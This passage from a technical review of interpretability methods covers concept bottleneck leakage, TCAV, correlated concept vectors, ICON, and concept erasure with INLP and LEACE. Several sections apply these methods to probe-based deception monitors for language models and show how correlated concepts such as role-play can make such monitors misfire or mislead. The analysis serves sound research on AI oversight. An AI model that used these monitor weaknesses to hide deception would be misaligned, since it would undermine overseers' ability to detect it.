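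Developers can penalise changes of this kind during training, as Debot and Marra do, or drop the whole side channel at random, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does. In the 2025 paper, the channel mostly helped with classes that the concepts couldn't predict, and a user can switch it off to get an answer from the concepts alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) rejects side channels and trains the label predictor to imitate an opaque network. That may produce a better rule for combining the concept scores, but it can't add information that the scores lack. If such a model becomes more accurate than its true concepts allow, the scores are leaking extra information about the label.

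### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, are a harder case because they don't keep the extra information in a separate channel. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

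An intervention sets p to 1 or 0. Suppose that for one photograph c⁺ = (1, 0.7) and c⁻ = (−1, 0.7), where the second number is a hint about the species. With p = 0.2, the label predictor receives (−0.6, 0.7). If an expert says the concept is present, p becomes 1 and the predictor receives (1, 0.7). The intervention corrects the first number but leaves the hint, which the user can't see because only p is shown.

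Training usually includes random interventions, which have much the same effect as L_int. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, each concept had a 0.25 probability of intervention, and models trained this way responded well to corrections even with 22 concepts. Models trained without random interventions responded well only after Espinosa Zarlenga added L_int.

Parisini and colleagues studied the same models in a 2025 preprint. They found substantial leakage whatever training settings they used, and called the models uninterpretable. Their wording is milder in the 2026 journal version. In its abstract, they describe the leakage about the task as "present by design" and also report leakage between concepts. They now say that the models may be ill-suited to high-risk applications.

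It is fair to say that these models leak "by design", since their vectors exist to make up for missing concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga would probably agree. Leakage between concepts is harder to defend as a design choice. The good intervention results are not evidence against leakage, because intervening on these models leaves the leaked information in place.

### Restricting what a score can hold

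*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss trains each score to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In principle, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

Their remedy adds a penalty, weighted by γ, on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that component Zⱼ contains about the image beyond its own concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is a squared distance that pulls the score towards +3 for every image with the concept and towards −3 for every image without it. Training also adds random noise, which masks small differences between scores. Someone intervening to mark a concept as present can then enter +3, because the label predictor normally receives a score near that value when the concept is present.

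To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties of the images out of the list of concepts. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the representation removed, beyond what the concepts reveal. The table compares a standard bottleneck with one under the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Withheld information, standard | Withheld information, penalised | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, penalised |
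|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| 3dshapes (solid shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty works completely on the two generated or staged datasets and only slightly on CIFAR-10. On the bird dataset, the reduction is about as large as the variation between runs. Concept accuracy barely changed, falling by half a point at most.

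The task in MPI3D was to name an object's shape, which the annotated concepts barely predict. The standard bottleneck's 99.9 per cent accuracy therefore came almost entirely from information that its concepts don't contain. Almudévar and colleagues say that the drop to 24.9 per cent shouldn't count against their method, since it shows that the model has stopped relying on that information. Espinosa Zarlenga considers a model with 24.9 per cent accuracy useless. Both points are right, and a developer who needs the shape should probably conclude that the list of concepts is wrong for the task.

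The standard model's representation also contained information that did not help with the task. It removed 7.4 per cent of the uncertainty about the position of the robot arm's vertical axis, compared with 11.3 per cent for an ordinary network, 15.5 per cent for a concept embedding model and none for the penalised models.

However, the penalty removes only variation that the concept's label doesn't explain, so it doesn't penalize an encoder for detecting savannah instead of stripes as long as the two always occur together.

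As a next step, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a variable to hold the useful information that the concepts leave out, so that the named scores can stay free of leakage. This would be a hybrid bottleneck with a restriction on its named scores, which is close to what Espinosa Zarlenga's definition requires. The restriction matters because in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, the named scores kept leaking after the model got an extra score.

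### Correcting a score and reading it

Both sides agree that concept lists are incomplete, that an accurate model therefore needs other information, and that this information can spoil interventions. They differ mainly in what they want from a score. Espinosa Zarlenga asks whether a model predicts well and responds properly when an expert corrects it. Parisini and colleagues, and Almudévar and colleagues, ask whether a score contains only information about the concept it is named after.

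A model can respond well to corrections even if its neurons detect concepts poorly. The ordinary network with 22 overwritten neurons responded to corrections, but an AUROC of 0.81 means that a bird without the concept scored higher than a bird with it in about one comparison in five. These errors matter to somebody who reads the neuron to find out whether the concept is present, but not to somebody who supplies the true value.

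A monitor is used in the second way. None of these papers tests a deception monitor, but their case for benign leakage doesn't seem to extend to one. Whoever receives an alert about a language model's reply usually doesn't know whether the reply was deceptive, so they can't enter the true value, and there is no later answer that a correction would improve. They have only the score, and if it rises for role-play too, they will read the schoolmaster's astronomy lesson as a probable lie.

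A hybrid bottleneck can put the extra information in another activation and leave the named concept's score unchanged, but a probe usually outputs a single number, so localization doesn't help here either. Any information about role-play in that number is mixed with the information about deception, and a reader who sees 0.7 can't tell how much comes from each.

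## Concept activation vectors that point at several concepts

Correlated concepts can also mislead analysts who use concept activation vectors (CAVs) to find out whether a network's output depends on a concept.

### The TCAV formula and its checks

In the zebra example, the analyst starts with a "striped" CAV, v, scaled to length 1. Thirty photos per concept were enough to fit such vectors in one of the tests by Kim and colleagues. If a(x) stands for the activations of a zebra photo x and h for the rest of the network up to the zebra logit, the derivative of that logit along v is S(x) = ∇h(a(x))·v, and the score is

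TCAV = (number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photos)

A score near 1 suggests that the concept raises the logit, a score near 0 suggests that it lowers the logit, and a score around 0.5 suggests that it has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of photos yield a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photos, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one network, this test eliminated a "dotted" vector that had scored high for zebras at one layer.

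The researchers also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the name written underneath, and varied how often the caption was right. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the object itself, and the TCAV scores followed it closely. But the caption vectors came from images in which the researchers had shuffled every pixel outside the caption, so those images contained no recognisable object. The result shows that TCAV can work when the audit set keeps two concepts apart, but an analyst with photos of neckties may not have such a set.

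### A score of 1.0 for a concept the output ignores

Suppose a layer has one activation for neckties and one for moustaches, and the logit for some class equals the moustache activation, so neckties have no effect on it. In the analyst's photos, neckties and moustaches have a correlation of 0.8, so fitting the "necktie" vector by a difference of means gives the direction (1, 0.8).

The logit's gradient is (0, 1) for every photo. The vector's length is √(1 + 0.64) ≈ 1.28, so the derivative along the normalised vector is 0.8/1.28 ≈ 0.62. This derivative is positive for every photo in the class, so the TCAV score for "necktie" is 1.0.

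The t-test doesn't help because each repetition replaces only the random photos. Moustaches remain common in the necktie photos, so every repetition gives a score near 1.0 and the concept passes as significant.

Leakage can also reverse the sign of a concept's measured effect. If neckties raise the logit by half as much as moustaches lower it, the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the derivative along the same vector is −0.23. The TCAV score is then 0, although a necktie raises the logit.

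Kim and colleagues' score uses only the sign of the derivative, though they note that one could use its size instead. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with the average of Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the score switches from 0 to 1. The table shows both scores for the class that depends only on moustaches, with α = 1.

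| Vector (necktie, moustache) | Derivative | TCAV | Smooth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.01) | −0.01 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0.01) | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.0 | 0.84 |

TCAV gives a vector with a 1 per cent leak the same score as a true moustache vector. The smooth score shows when a leak is tiny, but a score of 0.73 could come from either a leaky vector or a clean vector for a concept with a moderate effect.

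Schnoor and colleagues study random error rather than leakage. For a concept with no influence, the derivative stays near zero, and its sign can flip from one sample of photos to the next however many photos the analyst collects. Repeating the test brings the average score back towards 0.5. But a small leak always has the same sign. More photos reduce the random error until even a leak of 0.01 gives a positive derivative nearly every time, so a bigger audit set makes smaller leaks statistically significant. One of the settings of α that Schnoor and colleagues derive turns the score into the probability that the underlying derivative is positive. The underlying derivative is positive for the leaky necktie vector, so this probability also approaches 1 with enough photos.

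### Entangled vectors

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this problem entanglement. By their definition, the vector v₁ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

a⁺·v₁ > a⁻·v₁

for every pair of images in the second concept's audit set, where a⁺ is the activations of an image with the second concept and a⁻ those of an image without it.

The definition is very strict. Suppose a vector (1, 0.8) gives "necktie" a weight of 1 and "moustache" a weight of 0.8, and each activation is +1 when its concept is present and −1 when it is absent. A moustache without a necktie then scores −0.2 and a necktie without a moustache scores 0.2, so the vector doesn't count as entangled with "moustache". If the audit set includes such mismatched photos, a necktie vector counts as entangled only when its weight on "moustache" is larger than its weight on "necktie".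 If the set includes none, even the clean vector (1, 0) counts as entangled, because every photo with a moustache also has a necktie.

Nicolson and colleagues compare concept vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The team generated three versions of a dataset of simple shapes and trained a network on each. In the first, colour, shape and texture were independent. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, and in the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors was slightly positive in the second version. In the third, it was nearly as high as the similarity between two vectors for the same concept.

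Nicolson and colleagues then tested the class "striped triangles". With independent concepts, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When all red shapes were triangles, "red" scored high as well. They consider it unlikely that the network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. That isn't conclusive, because red is good evidence for a triangle in that dataset, and a network that gave it some weight could still classify all those images correctly. Images of striped red squares would have been a better test.

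Their similarity matrices also show that mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue, often point in partly opposite directions, so a "red" vector also represents "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues think this happens because the network has encoded that a shape has only one colour. But the fitting procedure could produce the same result by itself. Suppose a network has perpendicular activations for three equally common colours, and each image has one colour. The difference of means is then (1, −0.5, −0.5) for "red" and (−0.5, 1, −0.5) for "blue", and their cosine similarity is −0.5.

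The choice of negative examples mattered just as much when Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and fitted vectors for clinical concepts such as "regular vascular structures". The classifiers behind the vectors were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random images as negatives, but 60 to 75 per cent accurate with images that doctors had labelled "absent" for the concept. However, with these labelled negatives, the vector for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for its opposite, irregular vascular structures, and had zero or negative similarity with the other concept vectors.

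This is probably because both vectors had the same negatives. If the average activations for regular, irregular and absent structures were mutually perpendicular and equal in length, subtracting the "absent" average from each of the other two would give vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Both vectors would partly represent "has visible vascular structures".

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked plausible. For many of the clinical concepts, the scores were consistent across layers, and the irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect.

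They recommend that analysts fit vectors at several layers, check whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and remember that a high TCAV score may come from entanglement. The similarity check is the most useful of these for detecting leakage, but it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to include. If nobody fits a "moustache" vector, the check can't show that the "necktie" vector points partly towards moustaches. Agreement between layers is weak evidence against leakage, since a correlation in the audit set can affect every layer.

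Kim and colleagues knew that related concepts such as brown and black hair give vectors far from perpendicular, and they suggested using this to train relative CAVs, which separate the examples of one concept from those of another instead of from random photos. For neckties against moustaches, the class averages are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), so their difference points along (1, −1). A logit that depends only on moustaches has a negative derivative in that direction, which correctly shows that moustaches matter more than neckties. It doesn't show that neckties have no effect, and the analyst has to suspect moustaches beforehand to choose them for the comparison.

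### Classifier weights and signal patterns

The leakage described so far comes from correlation between concepts. A vector made from classifier weights can also mislead when the concepts are independent. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why, using the case of brain recordings.

Suppose one sensor records a brain signal s plus a heartbeat d, and another records only the heartbeat:

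x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The best classifier subtracts sensor 2 from sensor 1, so its weights are (1, −1). Sensor 2 gets as much weight as sensor 1, although it doesn't pick up the brain signal. In another example, the sensor that doesn't pick up the signal gets twice the weight of the one that does. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

The weights show how to extract the signal. Locating the signal requires its pattern, which is how the recordings change when the signal changes. Here the pattern is (1, 0). TCAV also requires a pattern, because its derivative is meant to show what happens when the concept is added to the activations. With (1, −1) as the CAV, an output that depends only on the heartbeat reading x₂ has a derivative of −0.71, so TCAV would give the brain signal a score of 0 instead of a neutral score.

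Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use patterns as concept vectors. For activations a and concept label t, their pattern-based CAV is

v = cov(a, t) / var(t),

and for a yes-or-no concept this is just the difference of means. They tested it on images to which they had added a known concept, such as a timestamp on a photo of a skin lesion. Subtracting the activations of the original image from those of the altered one gives the concept's true direction. The pattern-based vectors were closer to it than classifier weights were, at every layer and on all three datasets they tested, though worse at telling which images contained the concept. Pahde and colleagues accordingly recommend classifier weights when the aim is to detect a concept.

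The benefit depended on the network. Retraining one network to ignore the timestamp cut the share of its attention on the timestamp, as measured by a heatmap method, from 62 to 26 per cent with the pattern-based vector, but only to between 54 and 60 per cent with the classifiers. In two other networks, the share hardly changed with any vector.

Noise leaves a pattern unaffected only if it is independent of the label. Suppose the task that produces the brain signal s also makes the heart beat faster, so that s and the heartbeat d have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a variance of 1. The covariances with s are then 1.8 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, so the pattern becomes (1.8, 0.8). The heartbeat-only output increases along this pattern, so its TCAV score is 1.0. The classifier weights (1, −1) still recover s exactly, but they also differ from the brain signal's direction, (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues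 leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

Analysts can remove some correlations by choosing the examples differently. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends usually taking all the examples for a confounder's vector from one class. If most photos with a timestamp show melanomas and most without one show harmless moles, the difference between the two groups' mean activations mixes the timestamp with signs of melanoma. Using only melanoma photos avoids this, but the vector can still pick up other properties that correlate with timestamps among those photos.

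### Steering and right angles

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show that pattern-based vectors for correlated concepts still point in similar directions. They use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos labeled for 40 attributes. The matrix of cosine similarities between the vectors closely resembles the matrix of correlations between the labels. Attributes more common among the men in the photos, such as "beard" and "necktie", form one block of similar vectors, and attributes more common among the women form another. The vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" are also similar to each other.

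The effect appears in steering, which means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its output. Erogullari and colleagues encoded photos of faces in an image generator and added the "necktie" vector. The people in the new images wore neckties, but they also gained moustaches and eyeglasses. *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes the more general point that scoring concepts one at a time counts the variance two concepts share toward both.

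Their remedy is to fit all the vectors together and penalise any pair that isn't perpendicular:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV is the usual fitting error. Each row of C is one concept vector of length 1, so the entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between concept vectors. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty is the sum of the squared similarities between different concepts. The weight α (unrelated to the α in the smooth TCAV score) controls the penalty's strength.

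After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perfectly perpendicular, and the average AUROC for detecting the concepts had usually fallen only slightly. When Erogullari and colleagues trained vectors from scratch, penalty weights (α) between 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular vectors and a slightly higher AUROC than training without the penalty. Much larger weights made the AUROC collapse, because even random vectors satisfy the penalty if they are perpendicular. Among individual concepts, AUROC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair".

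These two measures can't show whether the vectors are now correct. In the necktie example, the fitted vectors are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Turning both equally until they are perpendicular gives the correct vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Turning only the moustache vector would also make the pair perpendicular, but the necktie vector would be unchanged and "necktie" would still have a TCAV score of 1.0. AUROC is also ambiguous, because a leaky vector often detects its concept better than a clean one on photos where the attributes are correlated. A small drop in AUROC may therefore mean that the penalty removed a leak.

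Steering is a more direct test. With the perpendicular vector, the generator added a necktie without the moustache and glasses, though the evidence is only a few example images. In a further experiment with a known answer, Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40 per cent of the blond photos and 0.5 per cent of the others. They also added a white box to half the photos with a timestamp and a tenth of those without one. The network learned to rely on the timestamp. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp vector from its activations slightly improved accuracy on photos with timestamps but noticeably reduced it on clean photos. With the perpendicular vector, the network did well on both.

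### Concepts that are related in meaning

A timestamp and a white box are unrelated, so it is reasonable for their vectors to be perpendicular. Many CelebA attributes, however, are related. For example, adding a goatee to a face makes "no beard" less true, and a "goatee" vector perpendicular to the "no beard" vector would have to leave out that relationship.

Kim and colleagues call the overlap between related concepts a "natural, expected property". Nicolson and colleagues say much the same about "blue" and "sky", and Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, expects some entanglement between similar concepts in a network for handwritten digits. Such overlap might explain the loss for "young", since CelebA also has labels for grey hair and receding hairlines, and a vector that has to be perpendicular to both loses some of the evidence of age.

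Forcing concept vectors to be perpendicular can make a concept seem to influence an output when it doesn't. Suppose a network represents neckties and moustaches along directions 60 degrees apart, and an analyst has found both exactly. One logit depends on moustaches but not on neckties, so its derivative along the necktie direction is zero. To make the vectors perpendicular, the penalty turns each of them outwards by 15 degrees. The derivative along the new necktie vector is −0.26 times the gradient's length, so the TCAV score is 0, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that neckties lower the logit.

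Erogullari and colleagues also let an analyst weight the penalty separately for chosen pairs, for example to enforce a right angle between the vectors for "necktie" and "moustache" but relax it for "goatee" and "no beard". They suggest choosing the pairs with the highest correlations or similarities, but those will include pairs that are related by definition, so someone still has to decide which overlaps are part of the concepts' meaning.

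An analyst who can edit the input can avoid this decision by using paired images, which Pahde and colleagues used as their standard. The analyst adds a necktie to each photo, changes nothing else, and averages the resulting changes in activations over many photos. Each photo has the same facial hair before and after the edit, so a correlation between neckties and moustaches in the audit set can't leak into the necktie vector, and any angle between vectors made this way comes from the network. Such edits are easy for timestamps, fairly easy for neckties and much harder for "deceptive", because turning an honest reply into a deceptive one usually changes its content, and often its tone and length as well.

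## Concepts that look important though the model never used them

Artefacts such as timestamps are easy to paste into photographs, so researchers can test an audit on an artefact that the network has never seen. *ICON decomposition* describes such a test on skin-cancer classifiers. The researchers removed every photo showing a microscope lens from the data and trained a network on the rest. They then pasted a lens artefact into more and more of the melanoma photos in the audit set, which raised the artefact's correlation with melanoma in that set from 0.30 to 0.94 without changing the network.

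Each auditing method scored nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, and the researchers rescaled its scores to add up to 100 per cent. In the last two layers, the linear probe's score for the microscope rose with the correlation and reached 12 per cent. ICON, the researchers' own method, scored the microscope below 1 per cent throughout.

The probe worked correctly. A network that recognises melanoma has activations that predict melanoma. If 90 per cent of the melanoma photos have the artefact and no other photos do, the same activations predict the artefact too. The mistake is to conclude that the artefact matters to the network's predictions because a probe can decode it. The researchers set the artefact's true importance to exactly zero, which is also an approximation, since an unfamiliar object pasted over a photo can disturb a network that never learned to rely on it.

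A method that always gave low scores would pass this test, so the researchers also trained nine networks with the artefact in 10 to 90 per cent of their melanoma photos. ICON's score for the microscope, measured at the output, rose from about zero to 43 per cent as the networks depended on it more.

### How ICON divides the variance

ICON estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains when all the listed concepts and the outcome are considered together.

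It begins with partial least squares, which finds the weighted sum of the labels and the weighted sum of the activations with the largest possible covariance. The procedure then subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search, stopping when a new pair would account for less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance.

Within each pair, ICON then ranks the concepts by their weights in the label sum and adds them one at a time to a regression that predicts the activation sum. Each concept gets credit only for variance that higher-ranked concepts left unexplained. A concept's share of the layer's variance is the sum of its credits over all the pairs, and the variance left over is the unexplained share.

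Suppose a layer has one activation, h = y + noise, where y is melanoma. Both y and the noise have variance 1, and a microscope label m has a correlation of 0.8 with y. Melanoma has the larger covariance with h, so it goes first and explains 50 per cent of the variance. The microscope label would have explained 32 per cent by itself, but after melanoma it adds nothing, and the other 50 per cent remains unexplained.

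This convention can also hide a concept that matters. If h = 0.6y + 0.5m with no noise, the network uses the microscope nearly as much as melanoma, but ICON assigns 92 per cent to melanoma and 8 per cent to the microscope. Swapping the two coefficients would swap the shares. The researchers acknowledge that no method can attribute shared variance uniquely, and they chose this rule to reduce false positives in screening. The rule risks missing real shortcuts, because these usually correlate with the outcome. Their test on nine shortcut-trained networks used an audit set with a correlation of only 0.30, so it doesn't measure how much ICON would miss at 0.94.

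ICON is also linear, so a large unexplained share may mean either that an important concept is missing from the list or that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. A concept's share of variance also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The microscope artefact had a visible share even in the early layers of the clean network, and disappeared only in later layers. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several layers and confirming any suspect concept with a separate test.

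### Simulated images and brain scans

The researchers used simulated images so that they could calculate each concept's true importance. Only 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concepts' importance scores grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and 1.0 to 1.2 with ICON.

ICON still misplaced 34 and 22 per cent of the total importance in the two hidden layers tested, while the best alternatives misplaced 52 and 39 per cent. For the network's single output number, ICON did slightly worse than an ordinary regression measure, the drop in explained variance when one concept is left out. In the last hidden layer, that measure needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's accuracy, whereas ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images. ICON's main advantage may therefore be with small audit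 sets.

One network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60 per cent accuracy. ICON attributed its output mainly to the participant's sex, while the probe also flagged several health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, so about two-thirds of the network's advantage over guessing had depended on that correlation.

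For a network that estimates age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status highest after age, while ICON assigned it almost no importance. A statistical test supported ICON. It checked whether the prediction still depends on a concept once age and seven other candidate concepts are known. The researchers' other check removes the correlation between a concept and age, but they couldn't run it for employment status because none of the youngest participants were retired.

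All these experiments used images or brain scans, and none tested a language model. The procedure could in principle be applied to text, but a conversation has no single outcome comparable to melanoma, and a list of 30 concepts would probably leave most of a layer's variance unexplained. Deception could account for a tiny share of the variance and still strongly affect what the model writes.

### Deleting a concept

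Amnesic probing tests more directly whether a model uses a concept, by deleting that concept from the model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with experiments on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context.

Deleting one probe's direction is rarely enough to remove a concept, because a new probe can often find the concept in what is left. Elazar and colleagues used iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a probe and projects the activations onto the probe's null space, the set of directions that don't affect its score. INLP then repeats this on the result with a new probe until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

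Deleting any directions can harm a model, so the researchers compared each result with the result of deleting the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with 94 per cent accuracy.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
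| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can decode phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, but deleting them there does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used them in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deleting a property, although six is a small sample.

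Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, found a similar gap for concepts discovered by an algorithm. For a small classifier of film reviews, concepts from principal component analysis could reproduce 85 per cent of its predictions. Deleting one concept at a time changed that figure by an average of 0.01 percentage points. The classifier may still have used each concept, since the others may have held the same information.

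The first row of the table shows a weakness of INLP. It deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves very little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties, and random deletions did more damage than INLP for two of them. They then tried two methods that delete at most one direction per class. The damage from removing grammatical relations fell from 85 percentage points to 15 with one method and 7 with the other, and both methods did more damage than random deletion.

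Random directions are a poor control for correlated concepts, however. If the model uses role-play, a deletion that removes role-play along with deception will do more damage than a random one, whether or not the model uses deception. Elazar and colleagues also tried giving the model the true labels of the deleted property and retraining its final stage. If performance recovers, the labels can make up for the loss, but labels for a correlated property may be able to do that too.

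### What a slanted probe deletes

A max-margin probe can put weight on a correlated concept even when the right features are sufficient. Kumar and colleagues show in Theorem 3.2 that if the probe uses both sets of features, INLP's deletion mixes them, and later deletions can't undo the damage. If the probe uses only the correlated concept's features, the deletion removes those and leaves the intended concept intact. Each further deletion also shortens the activation vectors, so enough deletions can destroy all the features.

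In the earlier picture with four replies, the max-margin probe for deception weighted the two activations equally. Suppose the network's output depends only on h₂, the role-play activation. Deleting the probe's direction replaces h₂ with

(h₂ − h₁)/2.

Deleting the probe's direction moves a deceptive in-character reply from (3, 1) to (1, −1), which flips the output. The output depends on deception only because of the deletion, but the analyst will conclude from the flip that the network had been using the concept of deception. Deleting a clean probe's direction would have removed only h₁ and left the output unchanged.

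Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained not to use the concept, whose value was the same in every training example. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced this classifier to guessing whenever the concept and the task were correlated, at every level they tried, but not when the two were uncorrelated, so the number of deletions can't be the only cause.

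In a test of INLP on synthetic text, the task was to detect number words and the concept to be removed was sentence length. Task accuracy fell to chance even when the two were uncorrelated, and fell faster when they were correlated. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. When the concept and task labels agreed in 80 per cent of examples, INLP had made a classifier that originally ignored length depend on it by the time accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

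Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly report these concepts as used. This is slightly unfair to Elazar and colleagues, who count a concept as used only if deleting it does more damage than a random deletion. But an unused concept would probably still pass that test if it were correlated with a feature the classifier needs.

### Whether LEACE avoids the problem

*LEACE* (2023) introduced one of the two more targeted methods that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tried. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. LEACE makes those averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

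r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

Here W whitens the activations, P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. A yes-or-no concept has only one such direction, so LEACE needs no repeated deletions. It also doesn't depend on which examples are hardest. In the four-reply picture, LEACE leaves h₂ unchanged, so it avoids the failure just described.

It doesn't avoid the problem when the concepts themselves are correlated. In the earlier two-activation model with a correlation of 0.8 and noise variance of 1, the difference of means for deception is (1, 0.8), and LEACE must delete that direction. The role-play activation becomes

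h₂′ = 0.68(h₂ − 0.8h₁).

The accuracy of an output that detected role-play from h₂ has now fallen from 84 to 60 per cent, although the output never used deception. Most errors occur on the common replies, where deception and role-play are both present or both absent and the two terms nearly cancel.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the conflict is unavoidable for linear methods. Suppose a score is higher for role-play, but deceptive and honest replies with the same role-play label have the same average score. Deceptive replies will still score higher overall, because more of them are role-play. An eraser that makes the overall averages equal must therefore either remove the linear signal for role-play or leave some linear information about deception among replies with the same role-play label. A newer method, SPLINCE, preserves the covariance between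 the activations and the role-play label, but it deletes the same direction and faces the same choice.

He and colleagues showed that erasing a concept can make a correlated one harder to detect. They used 19,237 chest x-rays, trying to detect collapsed lungs after erasing the concept of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. Erasing the tube concept with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Yet classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

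Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. With it, the detector's AUROC was 0.865, while tubes were about as detectable within a diagnosis as before. In the two-activation model, the same approach would leave h₂ alone and replace h₁ with 0.4h₂, so deception could be guessed only from role-play. But the analyst needs labels for the confounder and enough examples where the two concepts differ. In the x-ray data, only about 100 images per training run showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

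The same doubt applies to LEACE's results on language models. Erasing part of speech at every layer raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletions had no measurable effect. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, and *LEACE* attributes the difference to the loss of other information. Some of LEACE's own increase may have the same cause, since erasing "noun" may also erase information about which noun it is. Steering has the same weakness, because *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a steering vector is a special case of LEACE for activations that are already whitened.

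Even if erasing a concept changes nothing, the model may still use it nonlinearly. After LEACE erasure, nonlinear classifiers recovered attributes of celebrity photos with average AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.90. But He et al. trained those classifiers on the erased data, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out that a frozen model can't adapt in this way. The classifiers' success therefore doesn't show that the model itself can still recover the attribute.

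### When concepts share a direction

Interventions are most informative when they separate the directions a model uses from those that can merely be decoded. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small networks processed nested brackets, and probes could decode the nesting depth, the structural distance between brackets, and the most recent bracket still open. Deleting the directions for depth and distance hardly affected performance, while blocking attention to the most recent open bracket ruined it. Deleting directions and blocking attention are different kinds of intervention, so their effects aren't strictly comparable, but the near-zero effect of the deletions is still evidence that the networks didn't need those directions.

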